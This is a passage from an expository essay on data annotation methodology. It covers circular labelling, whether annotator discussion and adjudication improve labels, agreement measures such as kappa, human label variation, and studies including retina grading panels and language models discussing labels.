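To break the circle, Riezler requires at least one way of identifying the observations that doesn't use the theory under test. Naive annotators, hired for instance through an online platform, are one source of such labels. The researcher has to explain the task to them in everyday words and cannot rely on what experts leave unsaid. Riezler expects circularity to vanish because the theory's technical terms can't be communicated directly to these annotators, and proposes using agreement among them as a test for circularity.

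This is a good argument about reproducibility but a weaker one about circularity in the strict sense. A researcher can't simply ask naive annotators to label presuppositions, but can ask them whether "The neighbour has not stopped smoking" still suggests that the neighbour used to smoke, which is the negation test in plain words. If the classifier uses the negation test as a feature, the labelling is still circular, even though any team could now reproduce the labels.

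Labels can also come from a task outside the theory. Some researchers train programs that translate questions about geography into database queries, and count a translation as good if the database returns the right answer. Whether the answer is right does not depend on a theory of grammar. Riezler also mentions a comparison of parsers, programs that analyse the grammar of sentences, by how much they helped people search biomedical texts. This comparison ranked the parsers differently from the standard test against labelled newspaper sentences. Such a result is strong evidence of how useful the parsers are for that one task, but the ranking might change again for another.

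Riezler's remaining suggestion is to use data that people produced for their own purposes. Translators translate and customers rate films whether or not a researcher has a theory, so the theory cannot have influenced the labels. Patent citations are also data of this kind, since applicants and examiners write them for legal reasons, yet a model with the citations among its features still got a perfect but worthless score. An independent origin is therefore not enough, and researchers must also keep whatever determined the labels out of the model's input.

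### Objections to the argument

Riezler asserts that implicit knowledge causes the high agreement among experts, but does not measure it. Riezler's evidence is that the best agreement scores tend to come from experts and intensively trained annotators. But they would also agree more if they understood the material better and made fewer mistakes. Hiippala and colleagues base their statement about discussion on Riezler's, so it adds no evidence.

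A more philosophical objection is that no measurement is free of theory. According to the Duhem–Quine thesis, scientists never test an assumption alone, because every test also relies on assumptions about instruments and conditions. For example, anyone who weighs something with a spring scale relies on a law about springs. Riezler reports in a footnote that critics of Sneed's school see the seesaw as just one instance of this general problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions that one could dismiss the problem as a pseudo-problem or accept it as part of how science usually works.

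The thesis is a good reason not to demand theory-free labels, but Riezler only needs labels that depend on a *different* theory. A spring scale may be wrong, but there is no reason for its errors to match those of the law of the lever. In the invented example, the false law passed because the beam scale's errors matched the law's exactly.

The objection does count against the claim that a circular test can show nothing. Sneed's solution was to keep the theoretical quantities and test the theory on many cases at once, with each object's mass held constant throughout. This can work even with the faulty beam scale, on which an 80 kg adult would appear to weigh 20 kg. If Anna and Ben both sit 1 m from the pivot on one side, the false law and the faulty readings predict that the adult will balance them at (10 + 15) / 20 = 1.25 m. The adult will actually balance them at about 0.90 m, which reveals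 the error. Hagmann and Riezler's test without citation data similarly exposed the circle with a case that the original test had left out.

Models have also changed since 2014, when researchers still designed many features by hand. Neural networks now learn their own features from raw text or measurements, so researchers no longer supply a linguist's favourite test to the model as a feature. Circularity can still arise through the input, as it did in the patent and sepsis experiments, where the networks learned to pick out the defining information on their own. It can also arise through the training labels. If one team labels both the training and test examples, a model can learn the team's unwritten conventions and score well for following them.

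Circularity can also arise with language models, because a researcher can put the annotators' guidelines directly into the model's instructions. A close match with the human labels then shows that the model and the annotators apply the guidelines in the same way. That is enough if the researcher only wants the model to take over the labelling, but it is not evidence that the guidelines define the right thing.

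## The view that discussion makes labels better

Some researchers let annotators talk because they care more about correct labels than about an agreement score. Wood, Rodeghero and colleagues (2018) made this choice openly in *Detecting Speech Act Types in Developer Question/Answer Conversations During Bug Repair*. They recorded 30 professional programmers asking for help with software bugs, and two of the researchers labelled each turn of the conversations by its purpose, such as asking for clarification. The two discussed and settled each disagreement as it arose, producing one joint set of labels. This meant they could not calculate an agreement score, but they accepted that because they planned to train a program on the labels and worried that errors would affect it.

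Wood and colleagues also rejected the usual alternative to discussion, hiring more annotators and letting the majority decide. Annotators had to know the bugs to follow the conversations, and only two qualified people were available. They argue that annotators without this knowledge should not be able to outvote those who have it.

Majority voting can fail even when annotators are equally skilled, if what they are looking for is easy to overlook. Suppose three annotators look for a faint mark in an image, and each independently notices it 40% of the time. A majority notices it only 35% of the time (3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³ = 0.352), but at least one annotator notices it 78% of the time (1 − 0.6³ = 0.784). If whoever sees the mark can point it out to the others, discussion can more than double the share of marks that reach the final labels. Discussion can help in the same way when only one annotator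 remembers a rule. The calculation assumes that annotators recognise a real mark when a colleague shows it to them, and that nobody persuades them that they see one that isn't there.

### A procedure for reaching consensus

Oortwijn, Ossenkoppele and Betti (2021), in *Interrater Disagreement Resolution*, argue that annotators who produce reference labels should end up with an agreement score of 1. They see disagreement as a sign that the task is poorly designed or described, unless researchers want to collect different opinions. In one dataset, annotators had to decide whether "missiles explode" is true of some, most or all missiles. Annotators who think of the missiles that actually explode will answer "some", while those who think of what missiles can do will answer "most" or "all". Guidelines that specify the intended meaning would remove this disagreement.

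Their procedure has six steps:

- Step 0: The researchers formulate their question and derive a labelling task from it.
- Step 1: They write the guidelines, ideally with the annotators' help. The guidelines can change later, but if the task itself changes, the procedure starts again.
- Step 2: Researchers and annotators agree on definitions of the key concepts.
- Step 3: The annotators label the items independently.
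- Step 4: They compare their labels.
- Step 5: They look for the cause of each disagreement and resolve it. If the cause is an unclear guideline or concept, they return to step 1 or 2, and may have to label everything again.

If disagreements persist, Oortwijn and colleagues advise against letting one person or a majority decide the label, because a forced decision hides the defect in the task. They prefer that the team report the disagreement.

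One team followed the whole procedure to label paragraphs written by the philosopher W. V. O. Quine. The annotators scored each paragraph 1, 0 or −1 for how much evidence it contained about Quine's view of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. Their disagreements had five kinds of causes.

| Cause | Example | Resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear task or guidelines | Quine describes other philosophers' views | The team added a rule to score such paragraphs −1 |
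| Unequal background knowledge | A paragraph mentions "first philosophy" without explaining it | The team defined the term and relabelled the paragraphs that contain it |
| Inconsistent labelling | One annotator scored two paragraphs differently although they make the same point | The annotator corrected the labels |
| Different readings of the text | One annotator thought Quine was defending a view, and the others did not | The others persuaded the annotator that the text does not clearly show this |
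| Simple mistake | An annotator mislabelled a paragraph with a plain statement that mathematical logic is a hard science | The annotator corrected the label |

Kappa was about 0.65 after the independent labelling and 1 after the discussions. The annotators kept discussing until they agreed, so the procedure guaranteed the perfect score.

Another team labelled articles on the history of philosophy without first defining all its concepts. Kappa was 0.71 overall but only about 0.45 for two questions about "wide-scope claims", such as claims that span several decades. The annotators found that they had understood the term differently. They could settle each disagreement, but the labels they had agreed on were also in doubt, because they had assigned them before settling what the term meant. Oortwijn and colleagues conclude that a team in this position must recheck all its labels. Many projects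 adjudicate only the items on which annotators disagreed, so they would miss this problem.

The second team also attributed 62% of its disagreements to inconsistent labelling, 7% to simple mistakes, 21% to unclear guidelines and 10% to unequal knowledge. So about seven in ten were annotator lapses, which fits poorly with the claim that disagreement signals a badly designed or described task. Unclear guidelines may have caused some of the inconsistency, but the count is better evidence that annotators make many slips and can correct them together.

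The procedure is also closer to what Krippendorff requires than its emphasis on consensus suggests. Annotators label independently, and much of what they learn in discussion goes into the guidelines. Disagreements about how to read a particular text are the exception, and annotators settle these by persuading one another. Neither project gave its final guidelines to a second team.

### Arguing over questions with known answers

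Researchers need items with known correct labels to test whether discussion makes labels more accurate. For *Cicero*, Chen, Bragg and colleagues (2018) hired annotators online to judge whether a sentence shows that a person lived in a certain place. The official guidelines are intricate. For example, they count a national official as living in the country but don't count a city official as living in the city. The researchers chose 23 difficult sentences, condensed the guidelines into five named rules, and admitted only annotators who passed a test.

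Annotators who disagreed then discussed the sentence in pairs by text chat, and their average accuracy rose by 16.7 percentage points. In a comparison group, annotators only read someone else's written argument for the opposite answer, and their accuracy rose by 6.8 points. Discussion took much longer, an average of 225 seconds against 14 seconds for reading and reconsidering.

Chen and colleagues also tried a word game in which players choose the word that best fits some clues and avoids others. Twelve annotators improved from 66.7% to 98.8% accuracy. The experiment had no comparison group, but annotators earned a bonus for ending with the correct answer, so they had a reason not to give in just to be agreeable.

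These gains are large, and they probably made the labels more reproducible too. Annotators referred to the rules by their short names in 70% of all discussions, so they were often helping each other apply guidelines that any other team could read. But the researchers had picked questions with one correct answer, so the experiments could not show how discussion affects borderline items. In 16% of the successful discussions about sentences, an annotator also used reasoning from an earlier discussion with someone else. That reasoning led to correct answers, but an arbitrary convention could spread through a team in the same way.

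In *Resolvable vs. Irresolvable Disagreement*, Schaekermann, Goh and colleagues (2018) had online annotators in groups of two or three discuss either sentences of the kind Chen and colleagues used or whether product reviews were sarcastic, a task without clear answers. Groups could declare an item irresolvable, so they did not have to agree. Schaekermann and colleagues conclude that discussion can raise accuracy. However, once the analysis accounted for the reasons annotators gave for disagreeing, groups were no less likely to reach consensus about sarcasm than about the sentences. Annotators can evidently agree without a clear definition, so their consensus is weak evidence that an answer is correct.

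Groups were also more likely to agree when some members wrote much more than others. Perhaps those members had the best evidence and explained it, or perhaps the others gave up.

### Expert feedback on persuasion techniques

Most projects have no known answers, but they can compare their annotators with an expert. In *Annotating the Annotators* (2025), Bassi, Dimitrov and colleagues did this while two companies labelled 10,000 memes for 22 persuasion techniques, such as name-calling and loaded language. Two annotators labelled each meme independently and then met a third person to discuss every label and agree on a final set. Each week, an expert in argumentation relabelled 100 of the finished memes and met the team to explain the team's errors.

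At the larger company, the annotators' individual labels matched the expert's with a kappa of 0.13 to 0.38 over the course of the project, while the labels they settled on together matched with a kappa of 0.46 to 0.61. The annotators' agreement with one another before discussion was a poor guide to correctness, because its correlation with how well they matched the expert was low and not statistically significant. The study compared only about 13 weeks and could have missed a moderate correlation, but its results don't support using agreement as a substitute for checking the labels.

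Discussion may not account for all of the improvement. The errors that remained in the final labels included 1,102 techniques that the annotators had missed, 706 that they had reported but the expert thought were absent, and 193 cases where they had confused one technique with another in the same passage. If misses were also the main problem before the meetings, combining the two annotators' lists would have helped without any discussion. The expert was also checking memes that the team had already labelled, and those labels may have influenced the expert's own.

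Errors fell after the first weeks of feedback. Wrongly reported techniques came in sudden peaks that quickly subsided after the expert explained the mistake, but missed techniques remained common throughout. Bassi and colleagues suggest that annotators report the wrong technique when they misunderstand a definition, which an expert can correct, and miss techniques partly because they are tired or overloaded. This is plausible, but the study had no comparison group without feedback, and an unusually bad week is likely to be followed by a better one anyway.

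All these measurements treat one expert as correct. Annotators who meet that expert every week may learn the definitions better, but they may also learn the expert's personal way of deciding borderline items. Both would bring their labels closer to the expert's, but only learning the definitions better would bring them closer to another team's.

### Panels of eye specialists

Medical researchers have studied adjudication more closely, particularly for diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes). Doctors grade photographs of the retina on a five-step scale from no disease to the most advanced form. In *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (2017), Krause, Gulshan and colleagues had three retina specialists grade 1,813 images independently and then discuss every disagreement until they reached consensus.

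After discussion, the three specialists agreed that 210 images showed moderate or worse disease. Individually, they had detected between 74% and 82% of these cases, and a majority vote would have missed 25 of them, or 11.9%. Overall, the discussions changed the majority's grade for 113 images and made it more severe for 97 of them. This is what one would expect if one specialist often noticed something the other two had overlooked.

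The researchers also compared the consensus with the majority vote of three other ophthalmologists and looked for the cause of each of the 193 differences. In 36% of them, the ophthalmologists had missed tiny bulges in blood vessels, and another 20% were disagreements about whether a spot was real or an artefact, such as dust on the lens. Another panel would probably correct many of these mistakes in the same way. The discussions also revealed that some specialists had been looking for signs of swelling in a wider zone than the protocol specified.

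But the specialists also worked out more precise definitions among themselves for cases the scale did not settle, such as an image with numerous haemorrhages that might be moderate or severe. Another panel might have chosen different definitions. The cases counted as missed were also missed only if the consensus was right, and the same three people produced that consensus. Krause and colleagues therefore recommend comparing different adjudication groups.

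*Remote Tool-based Adjudication for Grading Diabetic Retinopathy* (Ali, Basham and colleagues, 2019) compared five panels of three retina specialists that each adjudicated the same 499 images. One panel met in person, and the other four worked remotely through a tool that passed disputed images from one specialist to the next until they agreed. Two of the remote panels used a rubric that broke the grade down into visible features. The kappas for agreement between the remote panels' final grades and the in-person panel's were 0.948 and 0.943 without the rubric, and 0.921 and 0.963 with it.

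This is the best evidence that adjudicated labels can be reproducible. If the panels worked out private definitions, these can't have differed much or affected many images. The kappas do make agreement look a little better than it is, because they are quadratically weighted. A two-step disagreement counts four times as much as a one-step disagreement, and most disagreements about retinopathy are of one step. In the data of Krause and colleagues, the weighted kappa between majority vote and consensus was 0.91, but the unweighted kappa for the same grades is 0.79. Of the 335 images graded by consensus as showing any disease, 31% had a different grade by majority vote.

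It is less clear that the discussions produced the match between panels. In *Evaluation of Diabetic Retinopathy Using the ETDRS Severity Scale* (2018), Domalpally, Trane and colleagues had images of 129 eyes graded on a finer scale by three methods without discussion, then repeated each method with different annotators. The methods were single annotators, majority votes, and pairs whose disagreements a senior colleague decided. Weighted kappa between the original and repeated grades was above 0.8 for all three methods and highest for majority votes. However, majority voting left 11% of the images ungraded, compared with 1.5% for the others, which may have removed some difficult cases.

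The annotators in that study were all certified and had more than ten years' experience at a central reading centre. Retina specialists likewise share years of training and an established scale. This shared background may explain much of the agreement between separate panels. If so, we can learn little from the result about projects that invent their own labels, such as those on memes or chatbot refusals.

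### Discussion among language models

Researchers can also have language models discuss labels. In *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators*, Tseng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave groups of three models 200 items from each of five specialised datasets, along with the written guidelines for each dataset. If the models disagreed about an item, each saw the others' labels and reasons and labelled it again, for up to two rounds. The table shows how often the models in one group, working alone, matched the experts' reference labels.

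| Dataset and task | Possible labels | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFinD: relations in financial documents | 22 | 73.0% | 67.0% | 62.5% |
| FOMC: statements on monetary policy | 3 | 74.0% | 69.5% | 68.5% |
| CUAD: clauses in contracts | 32 | 86.5% | 84.0% | 82.5% |
| FoDS: sections of legal decisions | 7 | 46.5% | 44.0% | 45.5% |
| CODA-19: parts of research abstracts | 5 | 84.5% | 72.5% | 77.5% |

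Discussion raised both agreement and accuracy on all five datasets, but agreement ended higher. It became nearly perfect on every dataset, on the legal decisions as well as the contracts. Accuracy on the legal decisions would have had to more than double to match it. Tseng and colleagues found that accuracy still tended to fall short of a modest ceiling, the share of items that at least one of the three models had labelled correctly at the start.

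The models' behaviour explains the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rarely changed its label, whether or not it was correct. The other two changed theirs more readily, but did not reliably keep the correct ones. Any change towards a shared label raises agreement, but it raises accuracy only if that label is correct. Newer, more capable models would probably start with higher accuracy, but this difference between the two measures would remain.

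Experts also produced the reference labels by consensus. If those experts adopted conventions that they left out of the guidelines, the models could not have discovered them through discussion, and some of the models' apparent errors may be reasonable readings of the guidelines.

### Better labels and a meaningful score

None of this evidence contradicts Krippendorff, whose objection concerns the agreement score and not the quality of the labels. A kappa of 1 among the annotators of Quine's paragraphs shows that they finished their discussions, and it would also be 1 if they had persuaded each other to accept wrong labels. A score from before discussion is still meaningful, but it describes the uncorrected labels. To find out whether the corrected labels are reproducible, researchers need a second panel, as in the study by Ali and colleagues.

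Wood and colleagues trained a program on their joint labels. Of the labels it assigned, 69% were correct, and it found 50% of those it should have assigned. Without an agreement score, a reader can't tell whether the program was poor or whether another expert would also have differed from the joint labels much of the time.

The case for discussion is strongest when annotators have overlooked something or misapplied a written rule. The argument from expertise is a sound objection to letting novices outvote experts, but it is not a reason for annotators to discuss their labels, because experts can label alone.

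Discussion also helps annotators find gaps in the guidelines, but other teams benefit only if the annotators write down what they decide. *Judgment Sieve* (2023) describes a method in which the whole purpose of discussion is to produce written guidelines. Participants who disagree about an item explain their criteria to one another and then jointly propose a guideline for similar items. The researchers can add this guideline to the task.

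## The view that one agreed label is the wrong aim

The views described so far assume that good annotation ends with one label per item that everyone can accept. Some researchers reject this aim for two independent reasons. The first is that labels used to train a model may not need to be as reliable as a scientific measurement. The second is that many items have no single right label, so a team that reaches one through discussion erases real differences between people.

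### Random mistakes and patterned mistakes

The customary agreement threshold of 0.8 comes from content analysts, who used labels to look for correlations. In *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, Reidsma and Carletta (2008) examined whether it also suits labels used to train and test models. They needed the true labels, which real projects don't have, so they invented a dataset of 3,000 items. Each item had one feature and one of five true labels, and they varied how strongly the feature predicted the label. They then corrupted the labels to imitate human annotators, with kappas from 0 to 1. They trained a neural network on 2,000 of the corrupted labels and scored it on the other 1,000 items twice, once against the corrupted labels, as a real project would have to, and once against the true ones.

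When the mistakes were random, the network scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones. Random mistakes contain no pattern to learn, so the network could ignore them even when kappa was very low. Some of its apparent errors were really errors in the test labels.

The result reversed when the simulated annotators overused the rarest label. The network learned to overuse it too, which inflated its score because it matched test labels that were wrong. When the feature predicted the label very strongly, this happened only if kappa was below about 0.55. When the relationship was moderate or strong, it happened at kappas that researchers usually tolerate, and when the relationship was weak, it could happen above 0.8.

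The two kinds of mistake have opposite effects on a network's test score. Suppose there are two labels and a network gives the true one for 80% of items. If annotators mislabel a random 20% of the test items, the network matches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of the test labels, so it looks worse than it is. Suppose instead that annotators always mislabel one recognisable kind of item, which makes up 20% of the data, and that the network learns to do the same but still gives the true label for 80% of the other items. It then matches 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 1 = 84% of the test labels but gives the true label for only 64% of all items.

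Reidsma and Carletta therefore want researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements instead of relying on a threshold. One check is to take the items on which two annotators disagree and see whether one annotator's label predicts the other's. This would reveal, for example, an annotator who often labels rhetorical questions as yes-or-no questions. The check needs at least three possible labels, because with two, each annotator's label on a disputed item determines the other's.

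### Agreement by luck

Beigman Klebanov and Beigman (2009), in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, also doubt that a high kappa makes a dataset fit for testing models. They assume that annotators all give the same label to easy items and independently flip a coin for hard ones. As in the earlier model of annotators who never talk, kappa is roughly the share of items that are easy. Coin flips sometimes match, so annotators also agree on some hard items. They call the share of hard items among those the annotators agree on "annotation noise".

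Suppose two annotators label 1,000 items with two equally common labels and agree on 900, for a kappa of 0.8. If they guess at random on hard items, they will match on about half of them, so the 100 disagreements suggest that about 100 of the 900 agreed items (11%) are also hard ones, whose labels are noise. With 95% confidence, the noise is at most 13.8%. Five annotators guessing at random would all agree on only 6.25% of hard items (2 × 0.5⁵). If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 items, kappa will probably be about 0.64, which is below the usual minimum, but at most 5% of the unanimous items are noise.

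High agreement is thus neither sufficient nor necessary for a clean test set. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman recommend testing models only on items to which all annotators gave the same label, and publishing an estimate of the noise. In the example with two annotators, they calculate that one model could beat another by up to 35 correct answers, or 3.9% of the test set, by chance.

Hard items can also harm training. In *Learning with Annotation Noise*, Beigman and Beigman Klebanov (2009) constructed a worst case in which hard items that resemble one another cause an algorithm widely used at the time to mislabel a fixed share of the easy items, however large the dataset is.

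Artstein and Poesio replied to Reidsma and Carletta that researchers measure reliability to find out whether labels capture something real, not whether a model can learn them. If an annotator calls every post in capital letters hateful, a network can learn the labels perfectly, but they record capitalization rather than hate. The reply is good because the simulations began with true labels, whereas a real project first has to show that its labels mean anything. It doesn't weaken the warning that a kappa of 0.8 may hide an inflated score.

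Riezler cites both papers as showing that high agreement doesn't guarantee reliability, and he attributes this to implicit knowledge. But neither paper deals with implicit knowledge. The causes they give are systematic mistakes and chance agreement, which can occur among annotators who share only the guidelines.

### Whether discussion creates the harmful pattern

Reidsma and Carletta did not simulate discussion, which could remove patterns from the labels or add them. An annotator who overuses a label, for example, may stop when a colleague objects. But a team that privately agrees on how to label a recognisable kind of item, such as a refusal followed by a few general remarks, creates a pattern that a model can learn. Decisions that the team makes case by case, without a consistent reason, would be much harder to learn.

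Some evidence suggests that models learn annotators' habits. Beigman and Beigman Klebanov describe an experiment by Reidsma and op den Akker in which models learned one annotator's biases and then did worse on another annotator's labels. Models may plausibly learn a team's habits in the same way, but this experiment concerned individuals.

Discussion also makes the pattern harder to detect. Reidsma and Carletta's simulated annotators made equally many mistakes but did not coordinate them, so kappa was low when the pattern was strong. When the whole team shares a convention, kappa rises but the pattern stays, and few disputed items are left to check.

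The noise estimate fails for a similar reason, because it assumes that annotators flip their coins independently. Suppose the team from the earlier model, whose members follow their conventions 90% of the time, labels 1,000 items, of which 400 are borderline. Two members agree on the 600 clear items and on 328 of the borderline ones, and disagree on 72. By Beigman Klebanov and Beigman's reasoning, about 72 of the 928 agreements, or 8%, would be on borderline items, but the actual number is 328, or 35%.

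### Items with more than one reasonable label

These calculations treat disagreement as a sign of mistakes or guesswork. *The "Problem" of Human Label Variation* (Plank, 2022) argues that it often has other causes. The question of whether a picture contains a bird has one answer, but if someone is asked whether everything is OK and replies "I'm just mad at my agent", readers can reasonably take that as a yes or a no. Plank calls such differences human label variation, and avoids the word "disagreement" because it implies that the views cannot all be right. The term doesn't cover errors such as slips of attention.

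Plank cites Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, who studied judgments of whether one sentence follows from another and found plausible variation in at least 20% of the data. According to *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), the disagreement in their study persisted as they collected more ratings, so noise alone could not explain it.

Plank considers distinguishing variation from error an open problem. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) offers a partial test for posts on the boundary between hateful and offensive, where annotators had highlighted the words that justified their labels. The average overlap between two annotators' highlights was about the same whether they had chosen different labels (0.586) or the same one (0.568), so annotators who disagreed had evidently noticed the same words. This is good evidence against carelessness, but annotators who had misunderstood the definition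 of "hateful" would also highlight those words.

A single dataset can contain both variation and error. In the Setswana political texts of *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), annotators confused "negative" with "neutral" more than any other pair of labels in every batch, which the study attributes to indirect criticism that reads like a statement of fact. Kappa fell from 0.92 to 0.60 over the project as confusion spread across all pairs of labels. The study attributes this decline to a worsening process, which included annotators labelling on autopilot.

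Variation in labels can also be useful for training models. *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse* (2026) concerns arguments that leave a premise or conclusion unstated. A model trained on majority labels found 60.8% of the implicit cases, and one trained on the full distribution of annotators' labels found 70.6%. The two models also had different training objectives, so the variation may not account for the whole gain.

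### Asking for opinions or prescribing a reading

Researchers can decide in advance whether they want labels to vary. *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes descriptive guidelines, under which annotators give their own views, from prescriptive guidelines, under which they apply a single view set out in the guidelines. A researcher studying what people find hateful needs descriptive guidelines, while a company training a model to enforce its content policy needs prescriptive ones.

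To illustrate the difference, they had three groups of 20 online annotators label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. Earlier annotators had disagreed about every one of these posts.

| Group | Instructions | Average agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | Give your own opinion, whatever others might think | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | Apply detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
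| Control | Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

The control group agreed no better than the group that gave opinions, and disagreed about much the same posts, which suggests that people given a short definition still relied on their own views. Detailed criteria raised kappa to 0.78 among strangers hired online, though the procedure included no discussion. This strongly supports the case for independent annotation with written guidelines, at least for a yes-or-no question.

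Röttger and colleagues also classified 11 existing abusive-language datasets, and rated those whose makers resolved disagreements by discussion or expert judgement as moderately or very prescriptive. This rating fits the purpose of discussion, but a prescriptive dataset is supposed to make its chosen view visible so that outsiders can examine and challenge it. If annotators settle on a view in conversation and never write it down, the labels neither record individual opinions nor follow a view that anyone else can read.

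### The consensus trap

In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Kapania and colleagues (2026) extend the criticism to the whole annotation industry. They collected 30,897 records from seven conferences on computing, language and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. They narrowed these to 346 papers through keyword searches and manual screening, and three researchers then looked for recurring themes in the papers.

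The "trap" is mainly majority voting, which they say silences minorities on subjective questions such as whether a comment is toxic. In one study they review, changing who sat on a simulated jury of annotators changed 14% of the decisions about toxicity. They add that agreement scores reward researchers for suppressing such differences.

They also describe ways for annotators to converge without talking to one another. Online workers who risk losing their pay guess what the client wants, and annotators who check a machine's suggested label tend to confirm it. Both behaviors would raise agreement even among annotators who obey Krippendorff's ban on communication.

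The review groups papers by theme and shows what can go wrong, but it does not estimate how common each problem is. Its search terms included "epistemic justice" and "perspectivism", which favour papers already critical of single labels. Munir and colleagues acknowledge a likely bias towards Western and English-speaking research.

They recommend that annotators deliberate and explain their reasons. They cite work on hate speech in conflict zones, in which annotators disagreed on up to 71% of cases and discussion among local experts brought out context that others had missed. This recommendation is in tension with their view that disagreement is a signal to preserve, but the two are compatible if researchers keep the original labels and the reasons as well as the outcome of the discussion.

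### How many annotators a repeatable comparison needs

If researchers keep every annotator's label, they need to know how many annotators to hire. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) studies this for comparisons between two AI models. Someone who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next, so 1,000 labels from ten people contain less information than 1,000 from 1,000 people. Earlier calculations ignored this and treated every label as independent of those for other items.

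The researchers used datasets that identify each annotator. In DICES, 123 people judged the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. In a collection of toxic comments, the same few people labelled all 20 comments in each batch. The researchers drew items and annotators at random from a dataset, with repeats allowed, to form a reference panel. A second draw of annotators for the same items represented a good model, and a third, with a share of its answers randomly changed, represented a worse one. They repeated this 1,000 times for each setting and checked whether a statistical test could distinguish the two models.

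The table gives the smallest number of labels at which the test succeeded when 20% of the worse model's answers were changed. "Tracked" means the simulation kept each annotator's labels together across items.

| Dataset | How the models were scored | Annotators not tracked | Annotators tracked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DICES | Match with the most common label | 25,000 | Not reached at 50,000 |
| DICES | Difference in the distribution of labels | 1,000 | 2,500 |
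| Toxic comments | Match with the most common label | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| Toxic comments | Difference in the distribution of labels | 1,000 | 2,500 |

Ignoring annotators' habits makes a comparison look more trustworthy than it is. Scores that use the whole distribution of labels needed far fewer labels on DICES, but they worked best there with 100 annotators per item, and most projects hire three to five. The models were simulated, and real models make patterned mistakes that may be easier or harder to detect.

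The method also depends on whom the annotators represent. If they had all discussed the task together, redrawing them at random would only resample one team. The calculation would then leave out the differences between teams, and its estimate of how many labels are needed would be too low.

### Whether low agreement is a fault

Researchers who want to preserve variation therefore have as much reason as Krippendorff to have annotators work alone. Suppose 60% of a population finds a post hateful. Annotators who work alone will split roughly 60 to 40, if there are enough of them. Five who talk until they agree will all give the same label, and the data will not show that the population is divided.

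Artstein and Poesio argue that a stock recommendation deserves more confidence when it comes from both an optimistic and a pessimistic analyst than when it comes from two like-minded analysts. Discussion can make annotators with different views like-minded, and their agreement is then weaker evidence about the item.

On Krippendorff's view, the descriptive group's kappa of 0.20 means the instrument has failed and the guidelines need repair. Röttger and colleagues think it suggests that people hold different beliefs about hate speech, which better guidelines would only hide. The right reading depends on what the labels are for, but a low kappa is not itself evidence of sincere differences, because it mixes what annotators believe with how consistently they express it. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) separates the two.

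Beigman Klebanov and colleagues had annotators revisit their labels for metaphors after four to eight weeks, and some retracted their own earlier choices. Part of what looks like variation between people may therefore be indecision within one person. Asking the same people again would help to separate the two.

Descriptive labels can also be reproducible, if reproducibility means that a second group from the same population would produce a similar distribution, rather than that two individuals would give the same label. This requires many annotators. For the post that 60% find hateful, the standard error of that percentage is about 22 percentage points with five independent annotators and about 5 with a hundred.

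## How much discussion raises agreement, and whether new annotators reproduce the labels

Supporters and critics of discussion both rely on testable claims. Agreement should rise when annotators talk. If it rises because the guidelines have become clearer, people who missed the discussions should produce the same labels using those guidelines. Several projects have reported how much agreement rises, but few have tested whether the rise carries over to new annotators, and most of those did so by accident.

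### Agreement before and after meetings

*You Never Know a Person, You Only Know Their Defenses* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studied online chats in which people look for emotional support. Two annotators who knew both psychology and language technology assigned each message to one of seven levels of psychological defence, from acting out to humour and seeking help. Two further labels covered messages with no defence and messages with too little context. The annotators practised on four batches of ten chats, meeting after each batch to review their disagreements and update the guidelines.

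Kappa was 0.496 on the first practice batch and 0.426, 0.642 and 0.667 on the next three. Each batch contained only about 115 messages, so each figure is uncertain by roughly 0.12 either way. The drop in the second batch, which followed a simplification of the procedure, may therefore be chance, but the rise in the third probably isn't. Kappa was 0.639 in the full labelling of 200 chats, so the gain lasted beyond the practice batches. However, both annotators then saw suggestions from the same AI program, which may have helped them agree.

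Agreement started much lower among the tweet annotators in *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*. While the guidelines were still in development, three linguistics students labelled 156 tweets in four sets and met after each set. Their alpha on whether a tweet contained an implicit argument was 0.018 for the first set, hardly better than chance. It reached 0.454 by the third set and fell to 0.310 in the fourth.

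Agreement rose after changes that another team could copy. From the second set on, the annotators had to write out the premises and conclusion they saw in each tweet. For the third set, the guidelines defined more precisely which claims about immigration and COVID-19 counted as controversial, because the annotators had kept disagreeing about this. But the annotators also discussed dozens of tweets in the meetings that produced these rules, so the scores reflect both the rules and the discussion.

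The study attributes the drop in agreement on the fourth set to Annotator 1, whose work deteriorated in streaks. The pairwise figures don't fit this explanation well, because Annotators 1 and 3 agreed with a kappa of 0.746 on that set. Alpha for three people is roughly the average of the three pairwise scores, so Annotator 2's agreement with the other two must have averaged only about 0.1. Whatever the reason, one person can evidently change a small team's score by a large amount.

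The two analysts in *Locating acts of mechanistic reasoning in student team conversations* compared their labels before and after discussion on one transcript, in which engineering students work out how long it takes to cover a ski resort in artificial snow. For the most advanced type of causal reasoning in each remark, kappa was 0.426 before the discussion and, on roughly the first half of the transcript, 0.638 afterwards. Agreement on whether students were describing the initial set-up rose from 0.407 to 0.886, but agreement on whether they were identifying properties, such as temperature or density, fell from 0.281 to 0.244.

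The study presents these scores as evidence of reproducibility. The score from before the discussion is some evidence, although the analysts had already written the rules for this transcript together. The score from after the discussion is much weaker evidence, because the analysts had labelled the same remarks before and may have remembered what they agreed on.

All three projects ended with higher agreement than they began with, but none had a comparison group that practised for as long without discussing the labels. Published series like these may also exaggerate the usual gain, because teams tend to stop revising once the score is high enough, and a batch can reach that score by chance.

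### Agreement after seeing the answers

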